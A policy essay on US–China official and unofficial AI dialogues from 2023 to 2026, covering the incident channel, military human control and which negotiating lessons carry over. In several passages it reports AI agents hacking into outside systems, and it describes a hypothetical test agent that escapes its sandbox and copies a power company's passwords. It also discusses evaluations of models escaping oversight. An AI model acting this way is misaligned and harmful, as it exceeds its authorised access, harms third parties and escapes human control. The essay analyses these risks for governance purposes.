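Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official AI talks, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The delegations were poorly matched. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, with officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. China seems to have wanted to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted to discuss particular risks.

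Both governments described the meeting as constructive, but they issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American controls on chip exports.

Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, blames China. In WBOI's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he said the Americans took the task seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, saying the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Hass's explanation fits the mismatched delegations better, and Center had his own team's performance to defend. Both could be right, since better preparation might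 only have revealed sooner that China had other priorities.

The two governments did agree on one point in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to the White House statement quoted in Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a Slovak news report. The commitment on nuclear weapons is narrow because it covers only the decision to use them. A president could still make that decision based on a false warning from an AI system.

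### The 2026 announcements

The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in Concordia AI's newsletter aisafetychina. Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start an official AI dialogue.

The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement didn't specify any subjects.

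Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months. At a meeting of G20 finance ministers around the start of September, he had only "limited discussions" about AI with the Chinese. Bessent explained in IANS's *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails* that He Lifeng, the vice premier Beijing had put in charge of the subject, wasn't there.

The first session took place later that month as part of the eighth round of trade talks, where He led the Chinese delegation. China's commerce ministry announced it in a single sentence, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and gave no details. Tariff negotiators had therefore taken over a subject that diplomats and security officials handled in 2024.

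In the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models (training a model on the answers of a better one) and threatened sanctions, KPBS reported. Xi and Trump still agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and on a communication channel for incidents.

Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), a Hungarian report on the direct US–China channel for AI incidents, notes that the two sides had already discussed how to notify each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security.

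### "AI" or "super intelligence"?

The White House called the new forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The Chinese government calls it an AI dialogue, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) doesn't mention the White House's name for it.

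When asked about the difference, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the question further. It did not adopt Trump's term, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* points out that the ministry neither confirmed nor denied his claim that Xi liked the term.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Trump uses it as a new name for AI in general, so for now the disagreement is mostly about wording. It could become a problem if an official later argued that a "super intelligence" agreement didn't cover an accident with an ordinary AI system.

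The presidents also differed in emphasis. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Earlier in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

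On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, including through overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met for about an hour in Shenzhen three days later.

The meeting went ahead partly because China had other reasons to hold it. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thought Beijing needed Trump's goodwill to prevent further export controls. The two countries also had a trade truce to protect, due to expire on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The meeting is therefore good evidence that a summit can survive a chip dispute, but weaker evidence that AI talks held on their own could.

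The two governments described the AI discussion differently. In the Chinese account, Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, 2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, 2026).

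Bessent's own wording varied from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave smaller actions to machines. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Trump, Xi and Putin did release a written declaration in Shenzhen about reducing nuclear risks, so the leaders were able to put a sensitive military subject in writing. The 2024 nuclear statement is narrower than what Bessent described but firmer, because the White House published it.

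On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of their content or timing. At the same news conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

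No public record has surfaced of the AI dialogue holding a separate working session in November. As of late November, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected tariff cuts and the trade truce to be on the agenda, but didn't mention AI.

### What the governments haven't settled

| Question | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Earlier official talks concerned incidents that affect national security | Whether a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash would qualify |
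| Who answers at each end? | Nothing | A named office in each government |
| Which agencies lead? | Bessent and He Lifeng were responsible for the talks before the September summit | Who will run the permanent dialogue, and whether they will also run the channel |
| What must humans decide in war? | Bessent's spoken account | Which actions are "major", how much human involvement is enough and how anyone would check |

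The definition of an incident matters because some serious cases may look like attacks. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, which carry out tasks online on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure wasn't deliberate. The AI company would probably know first, but neither government has said whether companies must report incidents to the channel.

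The choice of agency would affect which incidents officials understand. A finance ministry may be able to judge a market crash caused by trading software, but it would need help with a military drone or a dangerous virus. In September the presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It isn't clear which line an official should use if a military AI system malfunctioned.

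The cyber mailbox promised in 2015 took almost nine months to set up, so two months of silence doesn't mean the channel has failed.

### Did unofficial talks shape the official agenda?

Shanahan told KPBS that the 2024 nuclear statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". The commentary on the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue gives this some support, because it shows that experts from both countries agreed on the same principle at least six months before their presidents did. No comparable evidence exists for the 2015 promise on commercial espionage.

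But "only" is too strong, because Aisafetychina credits the official Geneva talks with producing the statement. Officials could also have arrived at the principle on their own, since it doesn't require either country to give up a weapon. No published record shows the idea passing from the experts to the negotiators. The unofficial talks plausibly contributed to the statement, and this is still the strongest case for their influence on AI policy.

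A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" on the list of results from the 2023 Biden–Xi summit without Track II, because officials needed time to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. This is weak evidence because the speaker was anonymous, had a stake in the talks and offered no documents. The summit also took place a year after the release of ChatGPT, when governments everywhere were paying attention to AI.

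Sarah Beran's account is more convincing because she was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council after China cut off military talks in 2022. In Track II meetings, her side suggested how to resume the talks, including at what level and on which topics, and then negotiated through official channels. She is about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, so she isn't neutral either. Her example concerns military talks rather than AI, and it shows that unofficial meetings helped officials test their own ideas, not that the meetings supplied new ones.

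The 2026 incident channel also resembles an earlier proposal by Xiao Qian, who represents Tsinghua in the unofficial dialogue with Brookings. On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began, Xiao called for communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested incident reporting and crisis communication two days later. The governments agreed on a channel in September.

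They had other reasons to want one. Bessent had spoken in May of a sudden jump in the abilities of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and the OpenAI hacks had shown that AI agents could cause an international incident without anyone ordering it. Xiao may have given officials the idea or heard it from them.

R. David Edelman, Hass's colleague in the Brookings dialogue, makes a more modest case for the talks. In their July 2026 conversation, he said officials rarely have time for long studies, so outsiders can explore ideas that governments remain free to disown. That freedom helps governments, but it also means officials who adopt an idea have little reason to say where it came from.

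## Which lessons carry over to AI safety talks?

Most of the lessons from the cyber and biology talks carry over to AI, though some need changes. It still makes sense to start with threats from criminals and terrorists and to include engineers. A contact point would help with accidents but could fail in a political crisis, as China's refusal of a call in 2023 suggests. Experts can still begin by defining terms, but only if they work quickly. Governments probably need leverage to win promises that require sacrifice, but not to exchange safety methods. Keeping talks away from shared laboratories and sensitive data is harder with AI, because even discussing testing can reveal secrets.

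### What is new about AI

Companies know more about the dangers of AI than governments do. In the spam talks, companies would also have had to make most of the changes, but officials could examine spam for themselves. Outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and safety groups hold much of the knowledge, while governments have the power to make policy and manage crises.

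Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model shows how much control a company can have over access to its AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. Its programme to help organisations defend themselves grew to 150 members in 15 countries. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, that no member was Chinese and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

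Models and the rules around them also change within months. On 9 June Anthropic released a version of Mythos with safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access, and Anthropic withdrew the new version from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the restrictions on that version but not on the more capable one.

An AI agent can cause an international incident that no government intended. Computer worms have spread beyond their makers' targets, but an agent can also choose new targets and methods. Xiao warns that a distrustful government may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack, and could retaliate for an accident.

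Finally, discussing evaluations (tests of what a model can do) can reveal capabilities, as explained in *Topics for track IIs*, a paper by Guest and Williams (2024) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. If a participant mentions that a company has started testing for a particular danger, the other side may conclude that the company's models are close to posing it. A company suddenly tightening its precautions could give the same impression.

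### Start with threats from third parties

Spam and the misuse of synthetic DNA were fairly easy to discuss because both countries could be victims. The same is true of AI misuse by criminals or terrorists, such as breaking into a power company or designing a toxin. Xiao thinks such misuse offers the clearest chance of early cooperation. The two governments could, for example, list the critical infrastructure they want to protect and the kinds of AI-assisted hacking they consider unacceptable.

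These lists would be more contentious than the spam report. A rule against using AI to hack power grids would presumably restrain governments as well as criminals, so the two sides would soon argue about attribution again.

It is also harder to control who uses AI. A DNA company can refuse a suspicious customer, but once a developer publishes an open model, anyone can download and modify it, and users may remove its safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all Chinese models are open. They expect Beijing to see any pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, and suggest that the two countries work on making these models more secure instead.

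Third-party threats are still the best place to start, but success there may not lead to progress on harder subjects. The EastWest Institute's talks moved from spam to hacking, but its second set of recommendations still left out the theft of business secrets. AI talks that begin with the threat of terrorism might never reach military AI, or the risk that a company loses control of its own model.

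### What two studies found about promising topics

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in official and company documents. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American texts in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards and companies' reports on their models. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labelled each relevant passage by the risk or type of governance it discussed. Two authors then separately rated the overlap between the two countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

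A comparison of US and Chinese documents found strong overlap on the risks of AI systems that are unreliable or provide users with too little information about how they work. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, and weak on privacy. On governance, documents from both countries supported using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of interested groups. They overlapped less on legal liability and on limiting access to data and computing power.

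This kind of agreement is easy to overrate because a government gives up nothing by asking for reliable products. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that common ground doesn't show where dialogue would be most valuable. The American evidence is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and the analysis draws heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which has since been rescinded. The researchers didn't formally measure how consistently they applied the labels.

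Kimmel surveyed seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China and six people who worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial talks about it. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were more doubtful that it would work. For them, only two topics scored above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Four topics did best on feasibility and value together:

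- AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The survey had so few respondents that one person could change the result. If one of the six AI specialists had changed a rating from 1 to 5, that group's average would have risen by two-thirds of a point. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. All the former officials were American, so the survey can't show what Chinese negotiators consider feasible.

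The difference between the groups still deserves attention. The former officials knew from experience how talks with China fail. The AI specialists had a stake in their own talks, but they may have known better which problems experts could solve.

Siddiqui and colleagues want the two governments to discuss tests for national-security dangers and ways to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which is close to what Kimmel's respondents favoured. They recommend leaving reliability to technical standards bodies. The two studies seem to favour different topics mainly because shared wording in documents is a poor guide to what officials should discuss.

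### Build a contact point that gets routine use

The cyber-incident mailbox promised in 2015 is the best precedent for this lesson, if Chinese participants were right about how much it was used. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh recommend a similar channel for AI. Staff would regularly exchange ordinary technical information through it, so that it would already be working when something serious happened.

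The balloon incident of February 2023 is a hard test for this idea. On 4 February, immediately after shooting down the balloon, the Pentagon requested a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Ratner (2023), a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that China had declined the request. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reported instead that the call "went unanswered", which makes it sound as though nobody was there to take it. *China rejects US call for phone talks* (Mo, 2023) reports that the Chinese defence ministry confirmed the refusal and said that by using force the United States had not created the "due atmosphere" for dialogue.

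China therefore chose not to talk, and regular use of the line would probably not have changed that decision. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on a separate line between the capitals had also gone unanswered in two earlier crises, after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. They also say the defence line requires 48 hours' notice, which would make it nearly useless for a fast-moving AI incident.

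Political disputes can also stop regular meetings. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue modelled partly on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. Participants would agree on definitions and notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 because of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

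Elmgren and Koh try to reduce this risk by keeping the armed forces out. They suggest that the State Department lead the American side with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests companies' models before release. China's foreign ministry could work with the internet regulator. Participants would use the channel to share technical facts, while other officials handled disputes over blame. This should make suspending the channel in protest less tempting, though in 2022 China also cancelled civilian talks on climate and drugs.

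A written alert has an advantage over a phone call because the other side doesn't have to agree to a conversation. A Chinese official who can't be seen talking to Americans can still read their message. But a mailbox that staff check twice a day would be too slow for some incidents. Lawfare describes a scenario in which an AI system in a third country starts amassing money on stock markets and trying to break into critical infrastructure, leaving Beijing and Washington only minutes to respond.

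The channel is worth using routinely because many incidents will probably be minor, and handling them will teach staff whom to contact and what information to send. It also needs someone on duty at all hours. Neither measure would oblige leaders to talk to each other in a crisis.

### Define terms before making commitments

The 2015 cyber agreement depended on the word "intent", and Kimmel points out that neither government trusts the other to judge it. AI creates similar problems with wording. According to Reuters, Bessent said in November 2026 that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". That human could be a general who approves the plan or an operator who approves every shot.

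Siddiqui and colleagues found that one Chinese testing programme classified hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much a model would add to what someone could already find on the internet. Two delegations could therefore agree to test models for chemical dangers but run different tests, one checking whether a model produces forbidden text and the other whether it makes a weapon easier to build.

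The nuclear talks took years to sort out misunderstandings of this kind, but AI specialists have less time. A glossary that took four years to write would describe models nobody used any more and rules that no longer applied. For example, a Chinese safety standard from February 2024 mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference.

Negotiators could instead define the few terms that a particular commitment needs and review them every few months. For the incident channel, Elmgren and Koh offer a starting point. They define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Gradual problems, such as a model that slowly becomes less accurate, don't count. Officials might want a lower threshold, but they could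 debate this definition now without waiting for a complete glossary of AI terms.

### Expect restraint to need leverage

China promised to stop commercial hacking after Washington threatened sanctions shortly before a summit. The 2015 statement on genome editing carried no penalty and didn't stop He Jiankui. Both cases suggest that people rarely give up something valuable just because experts agree they should.

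Some American officials would apply the same lesson to AI. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, as wanting safety agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. McGuire also wants tighter export controls to preserve the American lead. He argues that the controls would not rule out cooperation on safety, but he wants to keep them out of the safety talks.

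This makes it hard to use chips as leverage. In 2015 Washington could hold back sanctions if China made the promise Washington wanted. Export controls are already in force, and if the United States intends to keep them whatever China does, Beijing has no reason to offer anything to get them lifted. China also has more leverage now because it can restrict rare earth exports.

AI restraint would probably also require a bigger sacrifice than the hacking promise did. Xi may have wanted to stop his officers from selling stolen secrets anyway, and the promise still allowed China to spy for military purposes. A limit on training more capable models would affect an industry that both countries consider vital. It would also be harder to check. Victims and security companies can sometimes detect a break-in, but a company trains its models inside its own data centres.

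MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks shouldn't involve bargaining. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each government shares its methods and adopts precautions for its own reasons. They cite the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear decisions. Both governments already favoured the policy, so they had to negotiate only when and how to announce it.

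The US also seems to have needed little leverage to get the incident channel. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The presidents agreed to a channel within days. Both countries give up very little by setting up a warning system, so it would be wrong to expect them to agree as quickly to limits on their models or weapons.

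### How strong is the sceptics' case?

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, welcomes talks but warns that they could drift into binding limits. Its first historical example is the 1922 agreement among five naval powers to limit their battleships. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built freely, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The second example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

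R Street argues that AI would be even harder to police, because inspectors could count ships but have nothing similar to count in AI. This is mostly right. The closest equivalent is the computing power used to train a model. Biden's executive order required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount, and Chinese legal scholars have suggested thresholds too. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and to measure it inspectors would need access to data centres or honest reports from companies.

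Kimmel summarises further objections from American hawks. They say that China has been slow to enforce earlier cyber and trade commitments, and that long negotiations may suit it because they delay any change.

These are good reasons to avoid a treaty that nobody can verify, but few people expect one soon. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. R Street itself supports voluntary norms and crisis channels, and praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. This is close to the position of MacCarthy and Schonander, who want regular exchanges between technical specialists and no negotiation.

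In the modest version of the talks, if each government does only what it would have done anyway, it will be hard to show that the talks achieved anything. They would have to produce something visible, such as a better test that both countries adopted.

Xiao offers a Chinese reply to the sceptics, arguing that talks should aim to manage shared risks and avoid unnecessary crises, not to end the competition. This is sensible, but Xiao also says that it would help to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Sceptics could call that the kind of concession they expect China to ask for in return for talking. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip rules, so China hasn't insisted on it so far.

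### Keep talks independent of shared laboratories and data

The scholars who wrote the Tianjin guidelines could keep working when the virology partnership broke down over the Wuhan institute's records, because their work didn't depend on any such records. AI talks should likewise avoid depending on joint laboratories, shared training data or access to the other side's unreleased models.

That won't remove all the risk, because AI specialists carry much of the sensitive information in their heads. Guest and Williams worry that participants might pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, or reveal how capable their own country's systems are. The table shows how they sort topics.

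| Subject | Safer to discuss | Riskier to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Company precautions | Lessons from risk assessments and outside audits | Details of an audit that expose a model's design or training data |
| National rules | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| Keeping AI from dangerous users | When researchers should withhold findings | How a company protects its models from theft |
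| Safety research | Detecting abnormal behaviour; preventing accidents when AI systems interact | Methods that also make models more useful, such as better training with human feedback |
| Evaluations | Standards for independent testing; tests of whether a model can escape human control | Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking |

The last row creates a problem for the topics that Kimmel's respondents favoured. Testers often try to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities, so explaining a weapons test in detail could teach a rival how to bring out the same abilities. Guest and Williams think tests of evasion are safer to share, because it is harder to see how a rival could turn a model's ability to escape oversight into a weapon.

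That distinction has looked weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, which suggests that an agent able to escape its developer's controls may also be good at hacking. Guest and Williams had already acknowledged that research on evasion might help people build more capable agents.

Their sorting is also based on reasoned judgement rather than a record of actual leaks, and it doesn't cover spying on the participants. They don't try to decide how much leakage would be acceptable in return for greater safety.

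Members of the healthcare dialogue proposed running the same study separately in each country, which suggests a partial solution. AI developers could agree on a test, run it on their own models and discuss only whether the method worked. This would keep their results private, but neither side would learn whether the other's models were safe. The lesson carries over as long as neither side treats such an exchange as verification.

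### Include engineers as well as diplomats

The spam talks brought together people who ran networks, and they agreed on detailed practices that diplomats could hardly have written. By contrast, the 2024 Geneva meeting on AI drifted towards politics and trade, which MacCarthy and Schonander blame on its mismatched delegations.

The delegations were better matched in September 2026, but only because trade officials led both. R Street argues that the US Treasury is the right body for tariffs and currencies but has "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". Finance officials do have authority that engineers lack, and MacCarthy and Schonander want both groups to take part in the talks. A senior official can promise to pass on a warning but may need an engineer to judge whether it makes sense.

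Engineers matter even more in talks on AI than in talks on spam because they may be the only people who have seen a new model's failures. That knowledge also makes them the participants most likely to reveal secrets, so their employers may prefer not to send them. Government testers could replace some of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the main American developers, and China's internet regulator oversees safety assessments before release. These officials know a good deal about the models and answer to the governments that would have to act.

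Companies could also contribute without attending the talks. Kimmel suggests that Washington seek public comments on which safety measures would work less well without China, as it did on the new trade board. Chinese researchers might find it harder to respond frankly. Xiao says opportunities for direct contact have become more limited, and wants meetings online or in third countries where researchers needn't fear trouble over future travel.

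Including engineers does not guarantee results, since there is no record of any operator adopting the spam practices. AI talks need engineers to get the details right and someone with the authority to make companies and agencies adopt the resulting practices.

### An AI agent in a Chinese power company

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent finds security flaws. The agent is supposed to attack a practice network, but the staff set up the test badly, so it can reach the internet. It gets into the office network of a Chinese power company and copies passwords. Nobody ordered the intrusion, and it has not cut off anyone's electricity.

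The two countries would learn about it separately:

1. The Chinese company's security team notices a fast, skilful intrusion from rented computers in the United States. This is also what the first stage of a state attack might look like.
2. The American company sees unusual traffic and investigates. It can tell that the test has gone wrong, but Washington may not know yet.
3. Chinese officials have to decide whether to disconnect systems, accuse the United States or prepare to retaliate.

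A mailbox like the one promised in 2015 would be useful before anyone understood what had happened. Chinese technicians could send the times of the intrusion and the internet addresses involved. American technicians could ask the hosting company who had rented the computers, then contact the AI developer. This might take hours or days, depending on how often people checked the mailbox. The exchange would help stop the intrusion, but a technician's email would not persuade Chinese leaders that the US government was innocent.

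A scenario exercise held beforehand would help with that. At the unofficial meeting in Thailand, participants realised that nobody would believe a deadly failure by an algorithm was an accident. In a new exercise, participants could discuss what evidence would convince them that it was. They might settle on the company's instructions to the agent, a log of its actions and the time of the shutdown.

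The company would then know which records to keep. It might hesitate to share the log, because the log would also show how good the agent was at hacking. It would be better to discover this in an exercise than during a crisis, when lawyers and officials might have only an afternoon to settle it. But the exercise would be wasted if the participants never briefed the people on duty.

Through an incident channel, the US government could tell China directly that an American company's AI agent had entered a Chinese network by mistake, that no agency had directed it, and that the company would shut it down at a stated time. China couldn't verify the claims about intent, but it could check whether the intrusion stopped on time and whether the agent had done what the message described. An alert that arrived before China complained would be more convincing, since a government running a secret operation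 has little reason to report it.

The channel could still fail for two reasons. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, copied passwords might not count as an incident, because there is no immediate need for a large-scale response. Elmgren and Koh would also send clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels, but in the first hours nobody would know whether the copying was such an act. A lower threshold for critical infrastructure would solve both problems, but it would also cause more false alarms.

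The American company may also have no duty to tell Washington in time. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments haven't said what should happen after an alert.

The same arrangements would also have to work for incidents that begin on the Chinese side. If a Chinese company's AI agent entered an American power network, Beijing would be asking Washington to believe it was an accident, after more than a decade of American complaints about Chinese hacking. Washington would find that easier to believe if Beijing had already reported smaller incidents honestly, which is another reason to use the channel routinely.

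Chinese leaders refused to take a call in 2023, and they might do so again during a confrontation over Taiwan. A written alert could still reach the officials deciding how to respond, if someone was on duty to read it.
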